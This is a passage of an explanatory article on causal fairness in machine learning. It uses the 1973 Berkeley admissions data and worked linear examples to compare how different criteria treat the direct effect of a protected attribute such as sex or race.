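# Should the direct effect of a protected attribute count as unfair? The dispute in causal fairness and what each answer changes

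## What is the direct effect of a protected attribute, and what is it an effect on?

Causal fairness is a branch of discrimination research in statistics and machine learning that judges a decision by how a protected attribute influences it. A protected attribute is a trait, such as race or sex, for which law or policy restricts unequal treatment. For example, an employer may reject a woman because she is a woman, or because she lacks a qualification that fewer women have had the chance to acquire. Researchers draw these routes of influence as paths in a diagram and classify each as fair or unfair. The direct path runs from the attribute to the decision without passing through any other variable in the diagram, and the direct effect is the attribute's influence along that path.

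### The Berkeley admissions data

The field's standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for fall 1973. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) examined 12,763 applications to 101 departments. Overall, Berkeley admitted 44.3 percent of men (3,738 of 8,442) and 34.6 percent of women (1,494 of 4,321).

Bickel and colleagues then looked for the departments responsible and could not find them. Of the 85 departments they could test, four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected (26 fewer in all) and six had admitted significantly fewer men (64 fewer in all). The explanation was that women generally applied more often to departments that turned away most applicants of either sex. Women made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English, for example, but only 2 percent of the applicants to mechanical engineering.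 After allowing for this, they counted about 60 more women admitted than expected. They concluded that the admissions committees had been fair on the whole, and that upbringing and earlier schooling had steered women towards crowded fields.

Many later papers give a wider gap because they use only the six largest departments, which received about a third of the applications. *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*, the documentation for this dataset in the statistical software R, lists 1,198 admissions among 2,691 men (44.5 percent) and 557 among 1,835 women (30.4 percent). The 14-point gap that Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) give for Berkeley in *Causal Fairness Analysis* comes from this dataset.

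### Causal graphs and structural equations

A causal graph has a node for each variable, and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first may influence the second directly. The usual graph for Berkeley admissions has three nodes: the applicant's sex (A), the department applied to (M) and admission (Y). Its arrows form two paths from sex to admission, a direct one (A → Y) and one through department (A → M → Y). Department is called a mediator because sex may influence it and it may in turn influence admission. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one, because a missing arrow rules out a direct influence, while an included arrow still allows that influence to be zero.

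Behind the graph stand structural equations, one for each variable. Each equation computes a variable from its direct causes and from background factors that nobody has measured, written U:

A = f_A(U_A)
M = f_M(A, U_M)
Y = f_Y(A, M, U_Y)

Here U_M might stand for a person's leaning towards science and U_Y for the impression they made at interview. The equations define what would have happened under different conditions. To find out whether a rejected woman would have got in if she were a man, we keep her background factors fixed, set A to male, and solve the equations for M and Y again.

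Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate these equations with invented numbers. Half of the women and 70 percent of the men apply to science departments. Science departments admit 80 percent of applicants and arts departments admit 10 percent, whatever their sex. Then 45 percent of women and 59 percent of men get in, and none of this 14-point gap comes from the arrow A → Y. But the gap would be the same at a university where both sexes choose departments alike and committees raise every man's chance by 14 points. Comparing overall admission rates cannot distinguish the two universities, however many applicants are included. This is the main reason for using causal models to study fairness.

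The model treats U_M and U_Y as independent, which assumes that no hidden factor influences both the choice of department and the chance of admission. If there is such a factor, a comparison within departments can mislead. The statistician William Kruskal raised this objection with Bickel in the 1970s. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, found no later work on the example that had dealt with it.

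### The effects and their formulas

The standard definitions come from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A is 0 for men, who serve as the baseline, and 1 for women. Y(a) is the outcome a person would have if A were set to a, M(a) is the department that person would then choose, and Y(a, m) is the outcome if A were set to a and the department to m. E is the average over the population. The paper defines four quantities in these terms.

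The total effect is the whole change that follows from switching A, by every path at once:

TE = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

The controlled direct effect is the change when A switches and the mediator stays at a value that the analyst has chosen. There is one such effect for each department:

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]

The natural direct effect also switches A, but leaves each person in the department he or she would have chosen under the original A:

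NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)]

In a hiring case, Pearl explains, this is the expected change in the hiring of men if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women. The natural indirect effect does the opposite. It holds A at the baseline and moves the mediator to where it would have been after the switch:

NIE = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0)]

In hiring, the indirect effect is the change that would occur if men had the qualifications that women have and employers still treated them as men. This effect has no controlled version, because there is no variable we could hold fixed to block the direct arrow.

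The controlled and the natural direct effect can differ even for a single person. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the drug is zero for this patient, because without the drug the patient would have taken no aspirin for it to work with. The controlled direct effect, with aspirin fixed at a normal dose, is not zero.

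A fifth quantity covers association that owes nothing to A's influence. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, describe a company that hires on education alone, in a society where education makes people less religious. Believers and non-believers get jobs at very different rates, and yet religion has no effect on hiring by any path. Education is a common cause of both. The difference that would remain between the two groups if everyone had the same A is the spurious effect:

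SE = E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0]

Analyses of Berkeley usually assume that nothing in the model causes an applicant's sex. The spurious effect is then zero, and the total effect equals the observed gap.

### A direct effect computed by hand

*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, an extract from Freedman, Pisani and Purves's statistics textbook (1998), gives the figures for the six largest departments. Here the departments have numbers instead of their usual letters, because A stands for the attribute.

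| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted | Women's rate minus men's, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% | +20 |
| 2 | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% | +5 |
| 3 | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% | −3 |
| 4 | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% | +2 |
| 5 | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% | −4 |
| 6 | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% | +1 |

If there are no hidden common causes, the last column is a list of controlled direct effects, and the natural direct effect is their average, weighted by where the baseline group applied:

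NDE = Σ over m of [P(Y = 1 | A = 1, m) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0, m)] × P(m | A = 0)

With men as the baseline, each department is weighted by the number of men who applied to it. Department 1 contributes 0.20 × 825 = 165 extra admissions, and department 2 contributes 0.05 × 560 = 28. The remaining four contribute −9.8, 8.3, −7.6 and 3.7. The sum is about 188, and dividing by 2,691 men gives +7.0 points. If the committees had treated these men as they treated women applying to the same departments, about 51.5 percent of the men would have been admitted, instead of 44.5 percent.

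If the committees had treated women as men, applying the men's admission rates to the women's applications gives 556 admissions, against the actual 557. With women as the baseline, the natural direct effect is therefore practically zero. Freedman and colleagues weight both sexes by the pooled applications and get admission rates of 39 percent for men and 43 percent for women, a difference of 4 points. The same table thus gives a direct effect of 7, 4 or 0 points in women's favour, depending on whether the weights come from the men's applications, the pooled applications or the women's. The results differ because department 1, which had by far the largest difference in admission rates between the sexes, received 31 percent of the men's applications but only 6 percent of the women's.

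The same table shows why direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. Men would have lost 14.2 points by applying where women applied, so the natural indirect effect, with men as the baseline, is −14.2 points. Adding the direct effect of +7.0 gives −7.2, but the total effect is −14.2. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse switch, from women to men. That reverse direct effect is zero here. In linear models where the effect of A is the same at every value of the mediator, the reverse direct effect has the same size as the original and the opposite sign, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

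An average can also hide discrimination that runs in opposite directions. Bickel and colleagues illustrate this with two invented departments. Machismatics admits 250 of its 400 male applicants and 50 of its 200 female applicants, while social warfare admits none of its 150 men and 200 of its 450 women. Both departments discriminate heavily, yet the campus-wide measure that Bickel and colleagues propose, women admitted minus women expected, is zero. Switching A from male to female lowers the chance of admission by an average of 15 percentage points if the departments are weighted by men's applications, and raises it by 19 points if they are weighted by women's.

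### The unfair set and path-specific fairness

To turn any of these quantities into a fairness criterion, we have to choose an unfair set, which lists the paths from A along which influence is forbidden. Path-specific fairness requires that A have no influence along those paths and doesn't restrict the others. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) defines a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person's A been different along the unfair paths only.

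The computation gives different equations different values of A. Suppose the unfair set contains only the direct path at Berkeley, and the applicant is a woman. The equation for M receives her actual sex, so her department stays the same. The equation for Y receives that department and A = male. If the result differs from her actual outcome, the decision was unfair to her. If the unfair set also contained A → M → Y, A would change in both equations, and her department might change too. When the set contains every path, the criterion becomes counterfactual fairness, which requires that the prediction would have been the same had the person's A been different, with all the consequences of that change.

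Chiappa and Gillam hold that the influence of sex through choice of department is not unfair at Berkeley, so the direct path is the only unfair one. Bhadane and colleagues note that papers that use the example to motivate path-specific criteria commonly assume this. The assumption matches what Bickel and colleagues concluded about the admissions committees, though they did not regard steering women into crowded fields as harmless.

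Even with the set fixed, criteria differ in strictness. One may require only that the natural direct effect be zero on average, which can happen when biases in two departments offset each other. A stricter one requires that the effect be zero in each department, or for each applicant. Bhadane and colleagues show that, if there are no hidden common causes, admissions records cannot distinguish the department-level requirement from the applicant-level one, because the statistical test for both is whether admission is independent of sex within departments.

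### Outcome, prediction and decision

In the Berkeley data, the outcome was itself a decision. A predictive model adds more quantities that A might directly affect, and authors often discuss them all as if they were the same. Suppose a university trains a model on the 1973 records and uses it to select new students. The recorded outcome Y is whether the committees admitted an applicant in 1973. The prediction Ŷ is the probability of admission that the model outputs for a new applicant. The decision D is whether the university offers that new applicant a place.

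Researchers have to estimate the equation for Y, which describes how past outcomes came about, and doing so requires assumptions, whereas the university already has the formula for Ŷ. Anyone with access to the model can find the direct effect of A on Ŷ by changing A in the input, keeping the other inputs fixed, and comparing the outputs.

A has no direct effect on the predictions of an attribute-blind model, one that does not take A as an input. Zhang and Bareinboim state the general rule that where the graph has no direct arrow, the direct effect is zero. Pearl makes the same point about employers. If the law forbids them to ask about sex and they have no other sign of it, any remaining difference in hiring is due to the indirect effect. Suppose the university's model takes only the department as input and predicts that department's overall admission rate. Every applicant to department 1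 then gets a prediction of about 64 percent, so the direct effect of sex on Ŷ is zero there, although the direct effect on Y was 20 points.

Across the six departments, the blind model still predicts admission for 45.1 percent of men and 29.5 percent of women. This difference of 15.5 percentage points arises entirely through the choice of department. It is slightly wider than the difference in the records because the model averages away the advantage that women had in department 1.

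A model that takes sex as an input would predict 62 percent for men and 82 percent for women in department 1, and so would reproduce the direct effect in the records. *Mind the Gap* (2024) shows more generally that, under suitable causal assumptions, a protected attribute's direct, indirect and spurious influences on the score with the lowest squared error equal its corresponding influences on the true outcome.

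The equality no longer holds when someone turns the score into a yes or a no. If the university admits everyone whose score is at least 50 percent, it admits all applicants to departments 1 and 2 and nobody else, so sex has no direct effect on D, even though it has one on Ŷ. If the university raises the cutoff to 65 percent, it admits every woman in those two departments and rejects every man. The direct effect on the score was 20 points in department 1 and 5 points in department 2, but the direct effect on the decision is 100 points in both. *Mind the Gap* treats the cutoff's contribution as a separate term, so that an analyst can tell a disparity that already existed in the world from one that the cutoff added. A direct effect on D can also arise with a blind model, if an official who knows the applicants' sex sets a lower cutoff for one group.

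The meaning of a direct effect on Y depends on what Y records. At Berkeley, it was a matter of how committees treated applicants. In lending, Y is usually whether the borrower repaid, and a direct effect of sex on repayment would not mean that anyone had treated borrowers differently. Criminal justice cases are harder to interpret. Plečko and Bareinboim discuss COMPAS, a system that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict re-offending within two years, and ask how much of a 9-point racial difference in high-risk classifications is direct. Their diagram has a single node Y, but whether race directly affects the recorded offence, the risk label or the judge's ruling are three separate questions. The first involves the conduct of the police who make the record as well as that of the defendant.

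Most authors on causal fairness count the direct path as unfair, whichever other paths they also count as unfair, and Plečko and Bareinboim call the absence of a direct effect "the minimal fairness requirement". Others hold that some direct effects are legitimate, and that a criterion that forbids all direct effects restricts predictions and decisions that wrong no one.

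## How does the criterion change when the direct path is counted as unfair, and when it is not?

On a graph with a single mediator, A influences the outcome along two paths, one direct and one through M. An unfair set can therefore contain neither path, the direct path only, the indirect path only, or both. Each choice becomes an equation that a model's predictions have to satisfy. Let f(a, m) be the prediction that a model makes from the inputs A = a and M = m. If the direct path is unfair, the natural direct effect on the prediction must be zero:

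Σ over m of [f(1, m) − f(0, m)] × P(m | A = 0) = 0

If the indirect path is unfair, the natural indirect effect on the prediction must be zero:

Σ over m of f(0, m) × [P(m | A = 1) − P(m | A = 0)] = 0

The equation for the direct path compares predictions for the two groups at the same values of the mediator. The equation for the indirect path contains no predictions for A = 1, as the general formula in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2024) shows. If a university decides that only the path through choice of department is unfair and takes men as the baseline (A = 0), this equation restricts its model's predictions for men but not for women.

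When both paths count as unfair, the analyst still has to decide whether each effect must be zero or only their combined effect. When a path is permitted, the analyst has to decide whether the model may use it in any way that lowers its error, or only to the extent that A influences the real outcome along that path. These decisions can change the model as much as deciding whether the direct path is unfair.

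### A linear example with seven predictors

Suppose an employer wants to predict a job performance rating Y from an applicant's group A and test score M. Half of the applicants belong to each group, and

M = 2A + e
Y = 2A + 1.5M + u

where e and u are independent noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1. This is a special case of the linear model that Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, use as their opening example. Membership of group 1 raises the rating by 2 directly. It also raises the test score by 2, and each point of the score adds 1.5 to the rating, so the indirect effect is 3. The total effect is 5. Nothing in the model causes A, so the average ratings of the two groups also differ by 5.

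Consider predictors of the form Ŷ = c + aA + bM. The direct effect of A on Ŷ is a, the indirect effect is 2b, and the gap between the groups' average predictions is a + 2b. No predictor can anticipate u, which adds 1 to everyone's expected squared error. Apart from u and a constant, the prediction error is

(5 − a − 2b)A + (1.5 − b)e

A has variance 1/4, e has variance 1, and the best intercept c removes the constant. The excess loss is therefore

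(5 − gap)² / 4 + (1.5 − b)²

The first term is the loss from predicting a gap that differs from the real one. The second is the loss from giving the wrong weight to e, which represents differences between individuals in the same group.

The best linear predictor under a given constraint minimizes this sum. If the direct effect must be zero and the indirect effect is free, then a = 0 and the sum is (5 − 2b)²/4 + (1.5 − b)². Its derivative is 4b − 8, so the minimum is at b = 2. If the indirect effect must be zero, then b = 0 and the sum is (5 − a)²/4 + 2.25, which is smallest at a = 5. If the total effect must be zero, the first term is always 6.25, so the sum is smallest when the second term is zero, which requires b = 1.5 and therefore a = −3.

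| Constraint on the prediction | Best linear predictor | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Group gap | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2A + 1.5M | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Direct zero, indirect free | 2M | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Direct zero, indirect kept at 3 | 1.5M | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Indirect zero, direct free | 5A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.25 |
| Indirect zero, direct kept at 2 | 2A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4.5 |
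| Total zero | 1.5M − 3A | −3 | 3 | 0 | 6.25 |
| Direct and indirect both zero | a constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.5 |

The table omits the intercepts, which make the average prediction equal the average rating of 2.5. Plečko and Bareinboim's predictors have no intercept, so their formula gives an excess loss of 2 for the predictor 1.5M, instead of the 1 shown in the table.

### What a free path absorbs

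An attribute-blind model trained in the ordinary way is the second predictor in the table, 2M. Leaving out the attribute removes a direct effect of 2, but the gap falls by only 1. The weight on the test score rises from 1.5 to 2 because a high score is evidence that the applicant belongs to group 1, and members of group 1 get higher ratings at the same score. Within each group, an extra point on the test still goes with a rating only 1.5 higher, so the model's predictions differ too much between strong and weak applicants from the same group.

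The same thing happens more strongly in the opposite case, where the indirect path is unfair and the direct path is free. The best predictor is then 5A, which does not use the test score and gives every member of a group the same prediction, the group's average. The indirect effect is zero, as the criterion requires, but the gap between the groups is still 5.

Keeping the permitted effect at its original size prevents this. The gap then falls by exactly the effect the employer removed, to 3 without the direct effect and to 2 without the indirect one. The loss is higher in both cases because the model can't use the permitted path to compensate for removing the forbidden one.

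The loss added by counting the direct path as unfair also depends on which other paths already count as unfair. If permitted effects must keep their size, forbidding the direct effect adds 1 to the loss when the indirect path is permitted and 4 when it is already forbidden. If permitted effects can change size, it adds 0.5 and 6.25 respectively. In the trade-offs paper, Plečko and Bareinboim average the added loss over every order in which the paths could be removed. This is equivalent to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint loss. In this example, with permitted effects kept at their size, the rule attributes 2.5 of the total loss of 8.5 to the direct path and 6 to the indirect path.

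### Counterfactual fairness and the total effect

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduced the criterion of the same name, which counts every path from A as unfair. Take an applicant from group 1 with a test score of 3. The equation M = 2A + e gives e = 1, so in group 0 this applicant would have scored 1. Leaving out the intercept, the predictor 1.5M − 3A gives 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 in the actual case and 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 in the counterfactual one, so it is counterfactually fair. The predictor 1.5M gives 4.5 and 1.5, so it fails, even though it does not use A directly.

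Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that A does not influence. In the example, e is the only useful variable of this kind, and 1.5M − 3A is 1.5e written in terms of variables the employer can observe. To recover e, the employer has to subtract 2 points from the test score of everyone in group 1, which uses A directly. The criterion thus requires the employer to use the attribute to cancel its influence through the score.

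Kusner and colleagues illustrate the point with car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Writing X for the preference for red cars, U for aggressiveness and Y for accidents, they assume

X = αA + βU
Y = γU

An insurer that predicts accidents from X alone overcharges members of that race for their taste in cars. If the insurer uses both X and A, ordinary least squares gives the predictor (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A, which equals γU and is counterfactually fair. Leaving race out of the model therefore creates an unfairness that did not already exist in the world. Ordinary regression makes the right correction for the insurer because race has no effect on accidents, but the employer has to impose the constraint because A does affect the ratings.

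A counterfactually fair prediction can look unfair when two applicants are compared. If both have a score of 3, the one from group 1 gets a prediction 3 points lower. Kusner and colleagues reply in their supplement that this compares two different people, while their criterion compares a person with his or her own counterfactual self. The applicant from group 0 reached that score with e = 3, and the applicant from group 1 with e = 1.

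Setting the total effect to zero is therefore different from setting each effect to zero. The predictor 1.5M satisfies a rule against direct effects but violates counterfactual fairness, while 1.5M − 3A does the opposite. The only linear predictor that satisfies both is a constant. The gap is zero under both 1.5M − 3A and a constant, but switching to the constant raises the excess loss from 6.25 to 8.5 because the employer can no longer use e.

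Kusner and colleagues point out that a zero average total effect is a weaker condition than counterfactual fairness, because opposite effects on different people can cancel out. In the linear example, the two conditions are equivalent because A changes everyone's prediction by the same amount.

Their supplement also contains a path-specific version. In the Berkeley case, if only the direct path is unfair, the model may use the department but not sex. This version doesn't limit how much weight the department may have, so in the employer's case 2M and 1.5M both satisfy it.

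### The business necessity test

Earlier path-specific criteria required forbidden effects to be zero but did not constrain the permitted ones. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) argue that a permitted effect on the prediction should equal the effect of A on the actual outcome along the same path. They call the permitted paths the business necessity set, after the legal defence that a practice with unequal effects is needed for the job or the business.

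Their test takes a dataset, a predictor and a necessity set, and has four steps:

1. Decide which of the direct, indirect and spurious effects belong to the necessity set. The test does not settle this, and Plečko and Bareinboim leave it to law and social consensus.
2. For each effect in the set, estimate its size for the outcome Y and for the prediction Ŷ. If the two differ, the predictor fails.
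3. For each effect outside the set, estimate its size for Ŷ alone. If it is not zero, the predictor fails.
4. If no effect has failed, the predictor passes.

With a finite sample, statistical tests replace the exact comparisons. The procedure also works on larger graphs, one path at a time, although the number of paths can become unmanageable. Plečko and Bareinboim show that for any necessity set, there is a predictor that passes. They find one by minimising squared error with the required effects as constraints.

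In the employer's example there is no spurious effect, so the test compares the direct and indirect effects on the prediction with 2 and 3. Each necessity set then picks out exactly one linear predictor:

| Necessity set | Required direct effect | Required indirect effect | Predictor that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | a constant |
| Indirect | 0 | 3 | 1.5M |
| Direct | 2 | 0 | 2A |
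| Direct and indirect | 2 | 3 | 2A + 1.5M |

The other three predictors fail whichever set is used. The attribute-blind 2M has an indirect effect of 4, which is neither 0 nor 3. The predictor 5A has a direct effect of 5, which is too large. The counterfactually fair 1.5M − 3A has a direct effect of −3, which is neither 0 nor the matching value.

Under this test, moving the direct path from the unfair set to the necessity set requires the prediction to have the same direct effect as the outcome. If both paths are in the necessity set, an employer who could use A directly but prefers to rely on 1.5M fails the test, because the direct effect on the prediction is 0 instead of 2. The requirement is even odder when the recorded outcome is itself a decision. With men as the baseline, the Berkeley committees' decisions had a direct effect of 7 points in women's favour. If the direct path were in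 the necessity set, a model trained on those decisions would also have to favour women by 7 points. Matching the outcome is easier to defend when Y measures something the decision-maker has good reason to predict accurately, such as whether a borrower repays.

The two rules are equivalent when A has no direct effect on the outcome, which is nearly the case in Plečko and Bareinboim's COMPAS analysis. They estimate that race has a direct effect of about zero on re-offending and 6 points on the tool's predictions, so the tool would fail whether or not the direct path was permitted. They vary only whether the indirect and spurious effects are in the necessity set, and never include the direct path.

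For decisions made by applying a cutoff to a score, *Mind the Gap* divides business necessity into a weak and a strong form. Both require the effect on the score to match the effect on the outcome. Weak necessity also requires that the cutoff add nothing to the effect, while strong necessity lets it add any amount. In the earlier Berkeley example, a cutoff of 65 percent turned a direct effect of 20 points on the score in department 1 into one of 100 points on the decision. Only strong necessity would permit the additional 80 points. If necessity does not cover the path, neither the score nor the cutoff may contribute any effect along it.

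### Statistical parity and predictive parity

Plečko and Bareinboim designed the test to connect two well-known non-causal criteria. Statistical parity requires that predictions be independent of A. Predictive parity requires that, among people with the same prediction, outcomes be independent of A. No predictor can satisfy both, except in degenerate cases where outcomes do not depend on A.

An empty necessity set corresponds to statistical parity. The gap between the groups' predictions combines the direct, indirect and spurious effects, so it is zero when all three are zero. A set that contains every path corresponds to predictive parity, because the best unconstrained predictor satisfies it. That predictor gives each person the expected outcome for someone with the same characteristics, so everyone with a prediction of 6 has an expected outcome of 6, whichever group they belong to.

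In the employer's example, suppose the unconstrained model, 2A + 1.5M, predicts 6 for one applicant from each group. For the applicant from group 1, 5 of the 6 points come from group membership and 1 from individual differences, the term 1.5e. For the applicant from group 0, all 6 come from individual differences. At any given prediction, members of group 1 get 5 more points from group membership than members of group 0 and 5 fewer from individual differences. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that these two quantities cancel in every linear model of this kind if the predictor is the best one.

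If the employer counts only the direct path as unfair, its predictions satisfy neither statistical parity nor predictive parity. With 1.5M, the gap in predictions is 3, so statistical parity fails. Predictive parity also fails, because two applicants with the same prediction must have the same test score, but the one from group 1 can expect a rating 2 points higher. That difference is the direct effect the employer removed from the predictions.

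The correspondence is looser in the other direction. The counterfactually fair 1.5M − 3A satisfies statistical parity, since it depends only on e, but it does not pass the test with an empty necessity set. Passing with the full set does not guarantee predictive parity either. Suppose the employer adds a random number with mean 0 and variance 2.25 to every prediction of the unconstrained model. The direct and indirect effects are still 2 and 3, so the noisy predictor passes. But among applicants with the same prediction, those in group 1 now have ratings 2.5 points higher on average. The test compares average effects, which do not measure how well a model predicts individual outcomes.

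### Correcting a mediator and ignoring it

If the employer counts the indirect path as unfair and the direct path as fair, the rule in the table is to ignore the test score. With the direct effect kept at 2, the prediction is 2A and the excess loss is 4.5. Half of that loss comes from the narrower gap and half from discarding e, which is unrelated to the applicant's group.

Chiappa and Gillam avoid the second half by correcting the mediator. They first estimate the applicant's noise term, e = M − 2A. They then work out the score that the same person would have had in the baseline group, here group 0, and put this corrected score into the equation for Y together with the actual A:

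2A + 1.5(M − 2A) = 1.5M − A

For the applicant from group 1 with a score of 3, the corrected score is 1 and the prediction is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. The predictor 2A would give everyone in group 1 a 2. Both predictors have a gap of 2, but the excess loss is 2.25 with the corrected score and 4.5 with 2A.

The loss is 2.25 if the employer adjusts the intercept afterwards. Without the adjustment, the correction lowers every prediction for group 1 by 3 and does not change those for group 0, so the average prediction is too low. In their Berkeley experiment, Chiappa and Gillam averaged over both sexes instead of choosing one as the baseline.

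Chiappa and Gillam compare their approach with two earlier ones. Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser's method averages over every variable that A influences along an unfair path, and so loses the individual information in those variables. A method by Niki Kilbertus and colleagues also loses this information, because it chooses the coefficients so that the problematic variable cancels out of the prediction. Chiappa and Gillam's correction keeps the information, but the analyst may also have to correct variables further along the graph. In their linear model, M also influences a second mediator, L. Even if the arrow from A to L is fair, L inherits some of the unfair influence from M, so the analyst has to recompute L from the corrected M.

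The method depends on having the right equation for M. If the analyst leaves out a term from the true relationship, the estimated noise still carries information about A, and so does the corrected score.

Correction also changes the meaning of "direct effect". If we vary the inputs of the finished formula, 1.5M − A, the direct effect is −1 and the indirect effect is 3, so the predictor fails the business necessity test for every necessity set. Chiappa and Gillam would assign the subtraction of 3A to the path through M, since its only purpose is to undo what A did to the score. The direct effect is then 2 and the indirect effect is 0, as the employer intended.

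When the unfair set contains only the direct path, M needs no correction and the method gives 1.5M. When the set contains both paths, the method gives 1.5M − 3A, the counterfactually fair predictor. If the indirect path already counts as unfair, adding the direct path changes the prediction from 1.5M − A to 1.5M − 3A. This removes the remaining gap of 2 and raises the excess loss from 2.25 to 6.25.

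### Average effects and flexible models

All the predictors so far have been linear. Many machine learning models can take any shape, and this makes a rule about average direct effects much easier to satisfy. Nabi and Benkeser derive the best predictor of any shape when the average effect along the unfair paths must be zero. Its excess squared loss is

(effect in the unconstrained model)² / (variance of the constraint's gradient)

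The gradient measures how strongly the constrained effect responds to a small change in the prediction for people with a given A and M. For the total effect, the gradient is 2 for everyone in group 1 and −2 for everyone in group 0. Its variance is 4, and the excess loss is 25/4 = 6.25. This is the same as in the table, so flexibility does not reduce the employer's loss here.

For the direct effect, the gradient in group 1 is 2 × P(m | A = 0) / P(m | A = 1). This ratio is very large at low test scores, which are common in group 0 and rare in group 1. The natural direct effect weights each score by how common it is in group 0, so a model can change the average a lot by changing predictions for the few people in group 1 with low scores. The variance of the gradient is about 111, and the excess loss is 4/111, or about 0.04, compared with 0.5 for the best linear predictor.

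The resulting model hardly differs from the unconstrained one. It raises every prediction for group 0 by 0.04. For group 1, it lowers the prediction by less than 0.01 at the group's average score of 2, but by almost 2 at a score of −1 and by more at lower scores. Only about one in 740 members of group 1 scores below −1. The average direct effect is now zero, but the gap between the groups is 4.93. At a score of 2, membership of group 1 still raises the prediction by 1.96.

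Nabi and Benkeser recognise that constraints that hold only on average can place most of the correction on a small part of the population, and they suggest considering constraints that hold for each combination of characteristics. If the direct effect must be zero at every test score, the model cannot take A as an input. With no limit on the model's shape, the best predictor is then 1.5M + 2 × P(A = 1 | M), with an excess loss of 0.45 and a gap of 4.1, close to the figures for 2M. So an employer who counts only the direct path as unfair may end up with a gap of 4.93, 4.1, 4 or 3, depending on whether the rule applies on average or at every score, on the shape of the model, and on whether the indirect effect must keep its original size.

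## Why do most causal criteria count the direct effect as unfair?

The equations in the previous section work for any set of unfair paths, so they do not determine which paths belong in it. Authors choose those paths in their definitions and examples, and nearly all of them forbid the direct path, including some whose criteria would let an analyst permit it.

### How the main proposals classify the direct path

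Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, define direct discrimination as any influence the protected attribute has on the decision through the arrow that joins the two, so the direct effect counts as unfair by definition. In their example, race may influence a bank's loan decision either directly or through the applicant's zip code or income. They count the path through zip code as indirect discrimination and the path through income as explainable, because a low income is a good reason to refuse a loan. A mediated path is therefore discriminatory only if it passes through an attribute whose use the bank cannot justify. They apply no such test to the direct path, although they define discrimination in general as "unjustified distinctions in decisions".

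Zhang and colleagues count a direct effect as discrimination whenever it exceeds a threshold in either direction, such as 5 percentage points. By that standard, Berkeley's six largest departments directly discriminated against men, since the direct effect with men as the baseline was 7 points in women's favour. This result does not depend on why the departments admitted women at higher rates.

Niki Kilbertus and colleagues also classified the direct effect as unfair in 2017, using a different criterion. Their criterion, no unresolved discrimination, treats every path from the attribute as suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable. The attribute influences such a variable "in a manner that is accepted as nondiscriminatory", as Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) put it in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*. In their hiring example, education is a resolving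 variable, but a hobby that reveals the applicant's sex is not. No variable lies on the direct path, so nothing can resolve it. Similarly, a classifier satisfies justifiable fairness, the criterion used in *CausalPre* (2025), if every directed path from the attribute to the outcome contains at least one admissible attribute, and a direct path cannot contain one.

Kilbertus and colleagues also propose a criterion with the opposite default. It permits every path except those through a proxy, a variable such as a name that stands in for the attribute. The direct path contains no proxy, so this criterion permits it. The analyst's choice to forbid or permit paths by default therefore determines whether the direct path counts as unfair.

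Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser (2018) let the analyst choose which paths count as unfair, but they forbid the direct path in both of their data examples. With the COMPAS data, they remove the direct effect of race on re-offending from the predictions. With census data on income, they remove the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) leaves the choice of unfair paths to institutions, and Makhlouf and colleagues leave it to an expert on the case at hand. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) illustrates path-specific fairness with a single mediated path, from race through test scores to a university's decision, so the unfair paths need not include the direct one.

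The business necessity test also permits more in theory than Plečko and Bareinboim permit when they apply it. They include the direct effect in the necessity set when they prove that a suitable predictor exists, but for their COMPAS experiment they define the possible sets as groups of variables: the confounders, the mediators, both or neither. None of these sets can include the direct path, because no variable lies on it.

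That omission made little difference with COMPAS, where race had almost no direct effect on re-offending. It mattered more in their second experiment, where the task was to predict whether US government employees earn more than the median of $42,000. Being a man had a large direct effect on pay, and an ordinary predictive model reproduced it. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that the model violates the doctrine of disparate treatment. If they had put the direct effect in the necessity set, they would have counted the same match between model and outcome in the model's favour.

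Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Removing Direct Effects through Regularization*, treat only the direct path as unfair. Their criterion is much narrower than Kusner and colleagues' counterfactual fairness, despite the shared name. They call a model fair if it "does not learn the controlled direct effect" of the attribute on the outcome. They can ignore mediated paths because they first screen the model's inputs. An input must not precede the attribute in time, must not measure a discriminatory attribute, and must be relevant to the problem. In a lending case where race is the protected attribute, income would normally pass, but blood pressure or the race of the applicant's mother would not.

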